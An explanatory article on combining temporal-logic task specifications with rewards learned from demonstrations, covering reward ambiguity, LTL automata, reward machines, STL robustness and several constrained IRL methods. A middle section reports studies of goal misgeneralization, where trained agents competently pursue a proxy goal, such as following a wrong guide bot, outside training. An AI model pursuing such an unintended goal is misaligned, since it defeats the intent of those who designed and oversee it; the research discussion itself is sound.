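# Combining formal task specifications with rewards learned from demonstrations

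## Why do demonstrations leave the reward open, and what is a formal specification?

A person can teach a robot a task by performing it while software records what happens. A learning algorithm infers from the recording what the person was trying to achieve, then looks for behaviour that achieves it. Engineers who design chips and safety-critical programs instead write their requirements in a language with exact semantics, so that a program can check whether a system meets them. Researchers in robot learning combine the two methods by having people write down the part of a task that they can state exactly, such as an order of steps or an area to stay out of, and having the robot learn the rest from demonstrations.

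The main reason to combine formal specifications with learned rewards is that many different goals can explain the same demonstrations, and those goals can call for different behaviour in a new environment.

### From behaviour back to reward

A state is the robot's situation at one moment, such as the map cell it stands on, or its joint angles and the positions of the objects on a table. In each state the robot takes an action, and the environment moves to the next state, possibly with some randomness. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions, and a demonstration is a recorded trajectory of someone performing the task.

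A reward function assigns numbers to states, actions or whole trajectories. A trajectory's return is the sum of its rewards, though many formulations shrink later rewards by a fixed discount factor per step. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a Markov decision process, the standard model in this field. In ordinary reinforcement learning (RL), a designer supplies the reward function, and an algorithm searches for a policy with the highest expected return.

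Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrations. Ng and Russell formalised the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as extracting a reward from observed, optimal behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says they had two motives, to model how people and animals learn and to obtain a reward for training a capable agent. Ng and Russell also thought that a reward often describes behaviour far more compactly than a policy does. IRL is attractive for robotics because a copied policy covers only situations like the recorded ones, whereas a robot can maximise a reward on a map for which it has no driving demonstrations.

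### One demonstration, two rewards

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a yard. On the training map, it can reach the goal through 4 road cells or 6 gravel cells. The start and goal cells carry no penalty. A person demonstrates the task by driving along the road.

One candidate reward, A, gives −1 for every cell on the robot's path. Another, B, gives the same −1 and adds −10 for every gravel cell. The robot then moves to a new map, where the road route is 5 cells long and the gravel route only 3.

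| Map | Route | Return under A | Return under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 4 road cells | −4 | −4 |
| Training | 6 gravel cells | −6 | −66 |
| New | 5 road cells | −5 | −5 |
| New | 3 gravel cells | −3 | −33 |

On the training map, the road is the best route under both rewards, so the demonstration fits both. On the new map, a robot that maximises A takes the gravel, while a robot that maximises B stays on the road. A is right if the person drove on the road only to save time, but badly wrong if they wanted to protect the wheels, and the recording doesn't show which reason they had.

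The demonstration constrains the reward only loosely. Let w be the extra charge per gravel cell, so that w is 0 for A and 10 for B. On the training map, the road has the lower total charge when 4 < 6(1 + w), or w > −1/3, so even a small bonus for driving on gravel (a slightly negative w) fits the demonstration. On the new map, the road has the lower total charge only when w > 2/3. Any w between −1/3 and 2/3 therefore matches the person's driving on the training map but sends the robot over the gravel on the new one.

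Several reward functions explain the same demonstrations equally well, so recording the same drive a thousand times would not show which one is right. This problem is called reward ambiguity. Ng and Russell already treated it as a key issue and called it "degeneracy". According to *Reward Compatibility* (2025), infinitely many rewards fit, however many demonstrations there are. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that even a reward of zero everywhere fits, because it makes every route equally good.

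People are not perfect optimisers, and an IRL algorithm needs some assumption about how a demonstrator's behaviour relates to the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most algorithms assume some form of noisy optimality. In a popular version, maximum entropy IRL, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its return. Repeated demonstrations then give some information about the reward. Under A, such a demonstrator would take the gravel on the training map about 12% of the time, and under B practically never, so a hundred drives without gravel count against A. But if A is multiplied by ten, to −10 per cell, it also predicts almost no gravel drives on the training map. The robot would still take the gravel on the new map, where that route has a return of −30 and the alternative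 −50.

Algorithms return a single reward, so they need something besides the data to choose among the rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward that separates the demonstrated behaviour from the alternatives by the widest margin. On the training map, the road beats the gravel by 2 points under A and by 62 under B, so this rule favours B. It would favour B even if the person had only been in a hurry.

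Demonstrations on other maps give better evidence. One demonstration in the new yard would show whether the person's w is above or below 2/3. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved a similar general result, that demonstrations from sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity if the demonstrators follow a particular noisy model. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that the ambiguity does no harm where all the compatible rewards lead to the same outcome. For example, a robot that never leaves the training yard can use either A or B with the same result.

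However, robots are also used outside the settings they were trained in. In a household manipulation example from *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), a person shows a robot arm how to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. The arm may learn to avoid laptops, when the person meant that liquids should stay away from anything water can damage. Both interpretations fit the recordings equally well because every recording has one cup and one laptop.

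### Losing the goal and losing the skill

A robot with the wrong reward still plans a route on the new map, steers along it and arrives. Goal misgeneralization, or misgeneralization for short, is this competent pursuit of the wrong goal in conditions unlike those of training. A robot that had lost its skill would instead stall, wander about or hit a wall.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) produced both failures in the same simulated agent. In training, the agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. An expert bot beside it always visited them in the correct order, so following the bot earned reward. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles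 and accumulated negative reward. It would have done better by doing nothing or moving at random, which would usually have earned 0 or 1.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) had found the same pattern in a video game whose training levels always had a coin at the right-hand end. When the coin was somewhere else, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this behavior.

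In both experiments the designers had supplied a correct reward, and the policy acquired a different goal during training. With IRL the error can enter one stage earlier, in the reward itself, and even a perfectly trained policy will then pursue the wrong goal. The two problems have much the same structure, which Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalise in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* using a true goal and a proxy goal. A training environment is "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is "distinguishing" if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a set amount. If B is the true goal and A is the proxy, the training yard is non-distinguishing, while in the new yard the best policy for A loses 28 points under B. They prove that if distinguishing environments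 are rare enough in training, a policy can pursue the proxy everywhere and still count as nearly optimal. Their remedy is to have an adversary pick the training environments where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible return. This requires access to distinguishing environments and a trustworthy reward inside them, and a learner that has only recordings from one yard has neither.

A related lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that if two goals have the same optimal policies throughout training and diverge substantially somewhere else, then some fully capable agent passes training and pursues the wrong goal outside it. The lemma doesn't establish which goal a trained agent will actually end up with. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested this on 108 agents. Each agent was trained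 in mazes to reach an object of a given colour and shape, in one or two stages, and then put in mazes with two objects it had never seen together. The agents chose consistently enough that a single score per object predicted, for about 90% of held-out pairs, which of the two an agent would reach more often. Shape mattered more than colour, and values from the first stage of training survived the second. The agents had therefore settled on definite goals that their training reward had not determined. These are toy mazes, and the agents learned from rewards rather than from demonstrations, so how far the pattern carries over to robots is open.

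Engineers need to distinguish the two failures because a better model of the environment should help a robot that has lost its skill, but can make misgeneralization worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains that the robot then plans more competently towards the wrong goal. For example, a robot running on A with a better planner finds more gravel shortcuts. However, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) cautions that outside the laboratory a wrong goal may itself lead to failures of skill. Amin and colleagues also use "misgeneralization" for cases where a learned reward gives arbitrary scores to objects it was not trained on, such as modelling clay after training on a paintbrush, which need not involve a coherent wrong goal.

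### Requirements on sequences

The person who wanted to spare the wheels could have stated that requirement directly. A formal specification states a requirement so exactly that a program can check any trajectory against it. The most common language for this, linear temporal logic (LTL), comes from software verification. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed verifying programs by reasoning about how events depend on time, which suited concurrent programs especially well. He drew on a logic of tenses, and Vardi (2008), in *From Church and Prior to PSL*, traces the history from logicians' work in the 1950s to an industry-standard specification language in 2003. That history includes model checking, in which a program explores every possible execution of a system's model and either confirms the requirement or returns an execution that breaks it. Manganaris, Giammarino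 and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe how these methods reached robotics. Computer scientists had developed algorithms that construct a correct program from a formula, for programs that respond continuously to their surroundings. Robot controllers do much the same, and by 2009 roboticists had adapted the algorithms to build them. More recently, roboticists have applied the same languages to policies that robots learn.

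An LTL formula starts from propositions, basic true-or-false statements about the current state, such as "on gravel" or "at the goal". A labelling function assigns to each state the set of propositions that hold there. In the yard it gives {gravel} for a gravel cell, {goal} for the goal, and the empty set for the start and the road. A trajectory thereby becomes a sequence of labels, and the formula applies to that sequence. Besides the ordinary "not" (written ¬), "and", "or" and "implies", LTL has operators for time:

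- Next, X p: p holds at the next step.
- Eventually, F p: p holds now or at some later step.
- Always, G p: p holds now and at every later step.
- Until, p U q: q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.

People can nest these operators. Manganaris and colleagues use an office robot that must visit two offices repeatedly forever, stay out of the conference room while it is occupied, and reach the break room at least once. GF expresses the repeated visits, because it means that at every moment another visit still lies ahead.

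The rule for the yard is "no gravel until goal", or (¬gravel) U goal. The standard until operator, U, requires its second part to happen, so a robot that sits on the road for ever violates the formula even though it never touches gravel. In everyday English, "don't touch the gravel until you get there" doesn't imply that the robot must arrive. Logicians use a separate operator, weak until, for that reading. The formula also allows gravel after the robot reaches the goal. G ¬gravel would forbid gravel for ever, but would not require the robot to go anywhere.

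### From formula to automaton

Software applies the rule step by step by translating the formula into an automaton, a finite set of memory states with transitions that depend on the current label. This formula needs three states, called "under way", "done" and "spoiled". The automaton starts in "under way". If the new label contains goal, it moves to "done". If the label contains gravel and not goal, it moves to "spoiled". Otherwise it stays in "under way". "Done" is the accepting state and "spoiled" is a trap, and the automaton never leaves either. Three states are enough here because a finite stretch of behaviour can satisfy the formula. The office robot's endless rounds need a different kind of automaton, one that accepts a sequence if the sequence takes it through an accepting state infinitely often.

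The product model joins this memory to the environment. Each of its states is a pair, the robot's cell and the automaton's memory state. Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024), in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, spell out the rule: the cell changes with the same probabilities as before, and the memory state changes as the automaton dictates on the label of the new cell. Here is the gravel route in the new yard:

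| Step | Cell | Label | Memory state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | none | under way |
| 1 | gravel 1 | gravel | spoiled |
| 2 | gravel 2 | gravel | spoiled |
| 3 | gravel 3 | gravel | spoiled |
| 4 | goal | goal | spoiled |

The robot reaches the goal in the wrong memory state. If it had taken the road, it would have arrived in the pair (goal, done). The product model therefore has two distinct states for the map's single goal cell. The present state now includes the part of the past that matters for the rule, so learning algorithms that use only the present state can take it into account. Software can update the memory state as the robot moves, so nobody has to build the whole product model in advance.

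The formula rejects the gravel route whether the robot has learned A or B. It accepts both a 5-cell road and a 50-cell detour, so the robot still needs a reward to choose between them.

Physical robots rarely move in discrete cells, so their tasks can be better described in signal temporal logic (STL), which handles real-valued signals. STL uses numerical thresholds in place of bare propositions and puts time bounds on the operators. For example, it can express the requirement "Stay at least 0.2 metres from the gravel for the next 30 seconds, and come within 0.5 metres of the goal in that time." STL defines both whether a trajectory satisfies a formula and by how much. This second measure, called the robustness, is positive when the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it.

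A reward machine is an automaton that outputs a reward on each transition, so the reward can depend on history. For the yard, it could give −1 per cell and add −10 once, on the move from "under way" to "spoiled". Three gravel cells then total −13, compared with −33 under B. On a map with several ways onto the gravel, a reward that depends only on the current cell cannot penalize only the first gravel cell entered.

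Somebody still has to choose the rewards, and a correct automaton does not guarantee good ones. Kwon and colleagues give a small example in which a robot must collect an orange and a blue flag, in either order, without touching a yellow one. They give a reward of 1 for each transition that brings the automaton closer to acceptance, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step. A policy that picks up the blue flag after 10 steps and runs out of time before the orange one earns about 0.39. A policy that collects both, after 16 and 20 steps, earns about 0.34, so the robot does better by leaving the task unfinished. To fix this, they keep adjusting the rewards during training for as long as too few attempts succeed.

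## How can a written specification constrain reward learning?

Demonstrations can supply preferences that a formula leaves open, such as whether to take a short road or a long detour in the yard. Several research groups have built learners that take a human-written formula and infer the rest of the reward from recorded demonstrations.

### Adding the formula to the learning objective

*Learning from Demonstrations with High-Level Side Information* (Wen, Papusha and Topcu, 2017) describes an early learner of this kind. It uses co-safe LTL, the part of LTL in which any sequence that satisfies a formula does so after finitely many steps. This suits demonstrations, which are finite. For example, "no gravel until goal" is co-safe, but "never touch gravel" isn't, because a robot that has followed the rule so far can still break it later.

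Their algorithm translates the formula into an automaton and combines it with the map in a product model. It then replays each demonstration through the automaton to label every recorded step with a memory state. IRL algorithms normally assume that a demonstrator's next action depends only on the present state. Adding the memory state makes this assumption hold for tasks with several stages, such as collecting two parcels before driving home.

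The reward is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers describing a state or action that a designer chose in advance. For any set of weights, the algorithm works out a policy in which actions with a higher expected return have a higher probability. Ordinary maximum-likelihood IRL adjusts the weights until this policy makes the demonstrations as probable as possible. Wen and colleagues add a second term. For each possible starting state, the algorithm computes the probability that the current policy will satisfy the formula. This probability is 1 in accepting states, 0 in states from which the robot can no longer reach acceptance, and everywhere else the average over the states that may come next. The algorithm then minimises

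(−log likelihood of the demonstrations) − μ × (sum of the satisfaction probabilities),

where μ sets how much the formula counts. The formula therefore changes the reward weights themselves. The algorithm looks for a reward whose own policy both explains the recordings and satisfies the formula.

They tried this on a 10-by-10 grid. The robot had to visit two green cells in any order and finish at a yellow one, without entering a red cell. All the demonstrations started from the same blue cell, and none went through the upper right corner. The researchers then compared three learners by their chance of success from every starting cell:

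- Plain IRL gave the wrong sign to the weights for visiting green cells and avoiding red ones. One of its features marked the actions that appeared in the demonstrations, and the learner mostly copied those. It did worst where it had few recordings to copy.
- IRL in the product model did much better, but still gave little weight to avoiding red. Its chance of success was lowest in the upper right corner.
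- With the extra term, and μ at only 0.01, the weight on avoiding red became almost as large as the weight on copying. The chance of success was at least 0.962 from every starting cell and 0.999 on average.

Varying μ hardly changed the likelihood of the demonstrations but changed the average chance of success a great deal. This result is a direct measure of reward ambiguity. Many sets of weights explained the demonstrations about equally well, and the formula selected among them.

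In one experiment, deleting the "avoid red" clause from the formula reduced overall performance only slightly, because the learner picked up the avoidance from the demonstrations. Performance was much worse in some cells next to obstacles, though. A missing clause does more damage if it removes memory states, because a learner whose automaton doesn't record which green cells it has visited cannot recover that memory by adjusting reward weights.

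These tests used new starting cells on the same map. Lennon (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with High-Level Task Information (Year 1)*, a progress note from the US Army Research Laboratory, notes that the resulting policy applies only to the grid it was trained on. Lennon's project applied the method to a simulated training ground that might need a 250-by-250 grid. A robot there could learn to prefer road to grass and stay out of forbidden areas, but not reliably. It was unclear whether this was due to uncertainty about terrain or a deeper failure to transfer between places.

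### Requiring a minimum probability of success

With a bonus weighted by μ, the designer finds out only afterwards how often the policy will satisfy the formula. Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information*, instead let the designer set a threshold λ, the lowest acceptable probability that the robot satisfies the formula. Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales*, extended the method and tried it on a simulated vehicle. The learner looks for a reward and a policy that meet three conditions:

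1. Under the learned reward, the policy's expected return equals the average return of the demonstrations. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, it is enough to match the features, for example the average number of gravel cells per trip.
2. Among the policies that do this, the chosen one has the highest causal entropy. Entropy measures how unpredictable the actions are, and "causal" means that the measure conditions each action only on what came before it.
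3. The policy satisfies the formula with probability at least λ.

The second condition is used to choose among the many rewards and policies that meet the first. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) describes the maximum entropy principle as choosing the least biased explanation of the data. A policy more predictable than the demonstrations justify would add assumptions they don't support.

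An exact match with the demonstrations may be impossible because there are too few recordings or the demonstrator could see more than the robot can. The algorithm therefore alternates between two steps. It first finds the policy with the highest sum of causal entropy and expected return under the current reward, subject to the formula. It then adjusts the reward weights to reduce the gap between the policy's features and those of the demonstrations.

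The threshold λ limits how often the robot may violate the formula, and a robot with the wrong reward will violate it as often as the limit allows. In the yard example, suppose the robot has learned reward A, which subtracts 1 point per cell whatever the surface, and moves to the new map, where it loses 5 points by road and 3 by gravel. If it maximises entropy plus expected return, it takes the gravel with probability e²/(1 + e²), or about 88%. Adding the formula "no gravel until goal" with λ = 0.9 limits that probability to 10%. The best policy takes the gravel exactly 10% of the time, because both terms of the objective still favour more gravel. With λ = 0.98, it would do so 2% of the time.

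The algorithm allows the probability to fall short of the threshold but subtracts a penalty for the shortfall, so that the optimisation always has a solution. Djeumou and colleagues set the penalty to 10 points per unit of missing probability in their 2021 experiments. With that penalty, a robot in the yard that always took the gravel would miss a threshold of 0.9 completely and lose 9 points. Under A it would gain only 2 points by doing so, so the threshold holds. If A is multiplied by ten, the robot gains 20 points by taking the gravel, and it does so almost every time. Designers therefore need to choose a penalty that suits the scale of the reward, which is awkward when the algorithm is still learning the reward.

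Unlike Wen's formula, which changes the reward, the formula here restricts the policy, so the learned reward need not reflect it. If the restricted policy already avoids gravel, as the demonstrations do, its gravel count matches theirs whatever weight the reward gives gravel. Anyone who uses the reward on a new map therefore has to use the formula too.

### When the robot sees less than the demonstrator

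Robots can rarely observe the full state. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds observations to the usual model, and the policy must choose actions based on these instead of the true state. In the maze that Djeumou and colleagues used, the robot detects only the walls around its cell, so six corridor cells look identical.

This makes the optimisation much harder. With full observation, the algorithm can work with visit counts, the expected number of times the robot takes each action in each state. Expected return is linear in these counts, and causal entropy is concave in them. If two sets of counts each come from some policy, their average does too. The problem is then convex, so any solution that small changes cannot improve is the best overall.

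This property fails under partial observation. Suppose cells a and b look identical to the robot. One plan always turns left and passes a three times and b once. Another always turns right and passes a once and b three times. Averaging their counts gives two passes through each cell, with 1.5 left turns in a and 0.5 in b. To produce those counts, the robot would have to turn left 75% of the time in a and 25% of the time in b, but it cannot tell them apart. Mathematically, the problem comes from a constraint that multiplies two unknowns, the number of visits to a state and the probability of an action given an observation.

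The algorithm deals with this through a series of linear programs, optimisation problems in which everything is linear and which standard software solves quickly:

1. It starts from the current policy and that policy's exact visit counts.
2. It replaces the product of unknowns with a linear approximation that is accurate near the current policy.
3. It lets each action probability change only by a limited factor, so that the approximation stays reasonable, and solves the linear program.
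4. It computes the visit counts that the new policy would really produce, and from them the real value of the objective, including any penalty for missing λ.
5. If the real value has improved, it keeps the new policy and allows a larger change next time. Otherwise it goes back to the old policy and allows a smaller one.

The last two steps make up the verification stage, which earlier schemes of this type lacked. Without it, each round would start from the previous round's inaccurate counts, and the errors would build up. The procedure converges to a policy that no small change improves, though a very different policy might be better.

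The same programs can include the formula. The algorithm first forms the product with the automaton and marks every state from which the robot is certain to satisfy the formula. The probability of satisfaction is then the probability of reaching a marked state, which is linear in the visit counts. These counts must be undiscounted because a late success is as good as an early one, so the program needs a second set of counts and almost doubles in size.

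### The maze, the guards and the vehicle

In the maze, the robot had to reach the exit quickly while avoiding two bad cells, and it slipped with probability 0.1 on each move. The formula was G ¬bad ("never a bad state"), with λ = 0.9. Djeumou and colleagues compared demonstrations from an expert that saw only what the robot saw with demonstrations from one that saw the whole maze, a situation they call information asymmetry. The asymmetry reduced the learned policy's true reward by 57% without the formula, but made almost no difference with it.

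The 57% figure is for a policy without memory. A policy with ten memory states lost only 18% without any formula, so memory prevents much of the same loss. The formula also reduced the number of iterations by a factor of eight, but each iteration took longer, so the whole run was only about three times faster. The formula's advantage was larger when there were few demonstrations.

In an appendix, the researchers tested the maze with a formula and no demonstrations. When the formula required only "never a bad state", the best policy was mostly to stand still. When it required "eventually reach the exit" with probability at least 0.95, the robot got out but wandered, and earned a reward of 28.63 out of a possible 47.83. When the researchers added the true penalty for each step to either formula, the robot earned the full 47.83. The demonstrations in this maze therefore contributed little more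 than "be quick", which a designer could have written in one line. Demonstrations are worth collecting when the remaining preference is hard to write down.

The second test, a game called Avoid, was harder. The robot had to reach an exit without being seen by two guards. It did not know their routes and could detect them only when they were nearby. The formula was "not detected until at the exit", with λ = 0.98. The learned policy was optimal with the formula, whereas without it the robot failed to learn the task, seemingly learning only to avoid detection and collisions. The until operator probably explains part of this gain, because its standard version requires the robot to reach the exit, which it had not learned to do without the formula.

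The formula did not help in Intercept, where the robot has to catch a player before that player leaves the grid. Djeumou and colleagues explain that the reward features could already express the whole task and that the robot needed no memory to do it well.

The vehicle experiment used a simulated village with roads, grass and gravel. A person drove a Clearpath Warthog, a wheeled ground robot, to a waypoint by remote control 10 times. The learner observed only four grid cells around itself and identified the terrain correctly 90% of the time. It used the formula from the yard, (¬gravel) U goal, with λ = 0.9. The researchers then started the robot from positions not in the demonstrations. The robot with the formula drove to places the demonstrations had covered, followed the demonstrations from there, and reached a target without touching gravel, while the robot without the formula drove over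 gravel.

The routes clearly show that the formula helps, but the size of the improvement is unclear. According to the text, the gain in total reward of the learner without the formula "increases by 294%" relative to the learner with it. Read literally, this gives the advantage to the learner without the formula, which contradicts the routes. The baseline for the percentage is also unclear, so it is safer not to use the number.

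The comparison also favored the formula. The person had often driven over gravel in the demonstrations, so a learner that tolerated gravel was faithful to them. But the researchers scored both robots with their own reward, which subtracted 30 points for gravel and 2 for grass. The formula therefore contained information about that reward that conflicted with the demonstrations. This is a realistic use of a formula, since people do drive carelessly, but the experiment is more an example of using a formula to correct demonstrations than of using one to resolve an ambiguity in them. The experiment also used the same village throughout, although the starting positions changed.

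The vehicle's formula requires arrival under the standard definition of the "until" operator, which Djeumou and colleagues give in their paper, although they also describe the formula as not necessarily requiring it.

### Learning from violations

A designer can also first learn a policy with the objective unchanged, check it against the specification, and use any violations to correct the next attempt. Zhou and Li (2017) used a model checker in such a loop in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*. They wrote their specifications in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which can state probability limits directly, such as "the robot enters an unsafe cell within 64 steps with probability at most 20%".

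Safe demonstrations can produce an unsafe robot. In one experiment on an 8-by-8 grid, each move had a 20% chance of going in a random direction. The expert policy, which was optimal for the true reward, entered an unsafe cell within 64 steps 24.6% of the time. The learner received 10,000 demonstrations from this expert, none of which entered an unsafe cell, but the learned policy entered one 82.6% of the time.

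The demonstrations were a biased sample because they left out failures, which would have made up roughly 2,460 of 10,000 unfiltered runs. People who teach robots often show only successes, partly because a failure might wreck the machine. The learner here inferred that the goal was valuable, but it had no evidence that the unsafe cells were worse than the ordinary ones next to them, so its reward treated them alike. Lennon describes the same problem with terrain. Demonstrators avoid bad ground, so the recordings don't show which ground is merely worse and which is dangerous.

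Zhou and Li start from an existing method in which the learner repeatedly looks for reward weights that make the expert outscore all the policies found so far by the widest margin, and then computes the best policy for those weights. They add a check to every round:

1. The model checker computes the probability that the new policy enters an unsafe state.
2. If this is within the limit, the policy joins a set of safe candidates.
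3. If not, a second program produces a counterexample, a smallest possible set of trajectories whose combined probability already exceeds the limit.
4. The learner chooses new weights that favour the expert over the candidates and also favour the candidates over the counterexamples.

In step 4, a number k between 0 and 1 sets the relative weight of the two aims. It starts at 1, which is pure imitation. After a violation, the algorithm lowers k so that the next policy stays further from the counterexamples. After a safe policy, it returns k to 1 to try to imitate more closely again. The counterexamples stand in for the failures that nobody recorded. The new policy entered an unsafe cell 19.0% of the time with a limit of 20%, and 4.2% of the time with a limit of 5%. The learned reward now gave the unsafe cells low values.

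They repeated the test on two standard control problems, each with 2,000 demonstrations that never broke the safety rule. In cart-pole, a cart has to balance a pole for up to 200 steps without letting it tilt too far while the cart is off centre. In mountain car, a car has to rock its way out of a valley within 66 steps without speeding near either edge.

| Policy | Cart-pole: violations | Cart-pole: steps balanced | Mountain car: violations | Mountain car: steps to the top |
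|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 49.1% | 165 | 69.2% | 54 |
| Limit 30% | 17.2% | 121 | 18.9% | 64 |
| Limit 20% | 17.2% | 122 | 4.9% | never arrives |
| Limit 5% | 0.04% | 83 | not reported | not reported |
| Safest possible | 0.0% | 8 | 0.0% | never arrives |

A stricter safety limit can reduce performance, but it does not always do so. In cart-pole, a 10% limit gave 7.2% violations and 136 steps, better on both counts than the 30% limit. In mountain car, the policy for a 20% limit easily satisfies its formula but fails at the task. The formula restricts speed but does not require the car to reach the goal, so a car that stays in the valley satisfies it.

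Zhou and Li prove that, given a safe initial policy, their algorithm always stops and returns a policy that satisfies the formula and is at least as close to the expert as the initial one. This can be a weak guarantee, because in the worst case the algorithm returns the initial policy unchanged, and on the grid that policy may keep the agent in its starting cell. The guarantee also applies only to the model of the environment. The learner did not know the exact dynamics of cart-pole and mountain car, so the researchers estimated a model from samples, and the violation rates in the table come from checking that estimate.

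### What the designer has to know in advance

All three approaches need a model of how the environment responds to actions to compute the probability that a policy satisfies a formula. Wen and colleagues assume that the learner has the correct transition probabilities. Djeumou and colleagues assume this too, and also that the learner knows how often its observations are wrong. They name both assumptions as limitations. Zhou and Li can work with an estimated model, but with the drawback just described.

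They also need correct labels. In the simulated village, the vehicle often misjudged the terrain, but the algorithm calculated the probability of satisfying the formula from the simulator's own map, which labeled every gravel cell correctly. A robot in an unfamiliar place does not have such a map.

Finally, designers choose the features, and good features can provide much of the information the learner needs. Three of the five features in Wen's grid measured progress through the automaton or contact with red cells. On the 8-by-8 grid, the features measured distance to the four cells with the highest and lowest true rewards, so they already indicated which places mattered. If no feature distinguished the unsafe cells, no choice of weights could make the reward penalise them, and a formula that works through the reward could not keep the robot out. Djeumou's threshold still could, because it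 restricts the policy directly.

A learner can do without a model if it does not infer the reward. In *Automata Guided Reinforcement Learning With Demonstrations*, Li, Ma and Belta (2018) trained a Baxter robot arm to visit three coloured disks, either in a fixed order or in any order. The reward came entirely from the formula and measured how close the arm was to triggering the next transition of the automaton. People guided the arm through each task 50 times, and the recordings gave the policy a good starting point for reinforcement learning. The policy went from simulation to the real arm without further training. Because the reward was not learned from the demonstrations, it could not capture any human preferences beyond the formula.

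### Later work

Two papers from 2026 extend parts of these methods. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) uses counterexamples to repair decision-tree policies. In cart-pole, a verifier could prove an average of 63.8 steps safe before the repair and at least 92.7 after it. Without counterexamples, the same loop needed ten iterations to match what the full method achieved in two. Unlike the earlier tables, this comparison isolates the effect of the counterexamples. In a continuous version of mountain car, the method made an unsafe policy safe in 53 of 60 runs. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) applies a similar loop to problems with partial observation. If its algorithm stops and returns a controller, a model checker has confirmed that the controller meets the safety limit, whereas a penalty like Djeumou's can leave the limit unmet. However, both methods start from an existing policy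 or a known model, not from human demonstrations.

Some researchers still rely on demonstrations but no longer learn a reward from them. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) learns typical actions and their consequences from labelled demonstrations and introduces the formula only at runtime, so the same training can be used with many formulas. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2026) argue that a learned reward or policy is tied to its original environment and robot, and breaks easily when either changes. In their method, people write the safety requirements, and the rest of the task is learned from demonstrations as an automaton whose transition probabilities represent how people prefer to do it.

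The algorithm applies the safety requirements at every stage of building this automaton, so the result contains no unsafe behaviour. A planner then treats the surroundings as an opponent in a game and finds strategies that complete the task whatever the opponent does. For example, an underwater robot might have to visit a wreck and a shoal of fish while avoiding coral. The opponent is then the fish, which can swim anywhere. The planner returns a range of strategies, from those that follow the demonstrators' preferences most closely to those that require the least effort from the robot, and the operator chooses one.

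## Can a formula score or correct demonstrations?

A probability threshold like Djeumou's treats all violations alike, so a robot that clips the edge of the gravel counts the same as one that drives across it. Robustness, the graded measure in STL, distinguishes the two. Researchers use it to decide which demonstrations to weight more heavily and to adjust a recorded movement until it obeys a rule. It can also serve as a reward for partial progress.

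### Calculating robustness

Suppose a robot drives past some gravel and records its clearance at three moments as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8 metres. The rule is "always more than 0.2 metres". The margin at each moment is the clearance minus 0.2, which gives 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. "Always" takes the smallest margin, so the robustness is 0.1. The other operators follow similar rules:

- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
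- "Eventually" takes the largest value over time, here 0.6.
- "Until" looks at each moment in turn and takes the smaller of two numbers, the second part's value at that moment and the first part's lowest value up to then. The robustness is the largest of these results.

"Always" is a minimum because it is a long chain of "ands", one per moment, and "eventually" is a maximum because it is a chain of "ors". The rules also apply to nested formulas. Suppose the robot must also eventually come within 0.5 metres of the goal, and its distances from the goal are 3, 1.5 and 0.1 metres. Its best margin is 0.4. The robustness of the two requirements together is the smaller of this and the first requirement's margin of 0.1, so it is 0.1. If the robot had stopped 1.5 metres away, the combined robustness would be −1.

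Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) point out in *GradSTL* that a robustness of exactly zero does not show whether the trajectory satisfies the formula. They also stress that the result depends on when the samples were taken. In the example, the robot could have touched the gravel between two readings.

For unfinished trajectories, *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses an interval that must contain the final robustness value. After the first two readings above, the gravel rule's robustness can no longer exceed 0.1, and it cannot fall below −0.2 because clearance is never negative.

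### Ranking imperfect demonstrations

Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021), in *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, accept demonstrations that are slow, incomplete or unsafe. In their grid worlds, a person clicked a path from start to goal. Three formulas described the task: never touch an obstacle, eventually reach the goal, and reach it as fast as possible. The method turns the demonstrations into a reward as follows:

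1. The designer states which requirements depend on which. Each requirement's weight is the total number of requirements minus the number it depends on, which gives 3, 2 and 1. A softmax, which exponentiates the weights and rescales them to add up to 1, turns these into about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
2. The score of a demonstration is the weighted sum of its robustness values.
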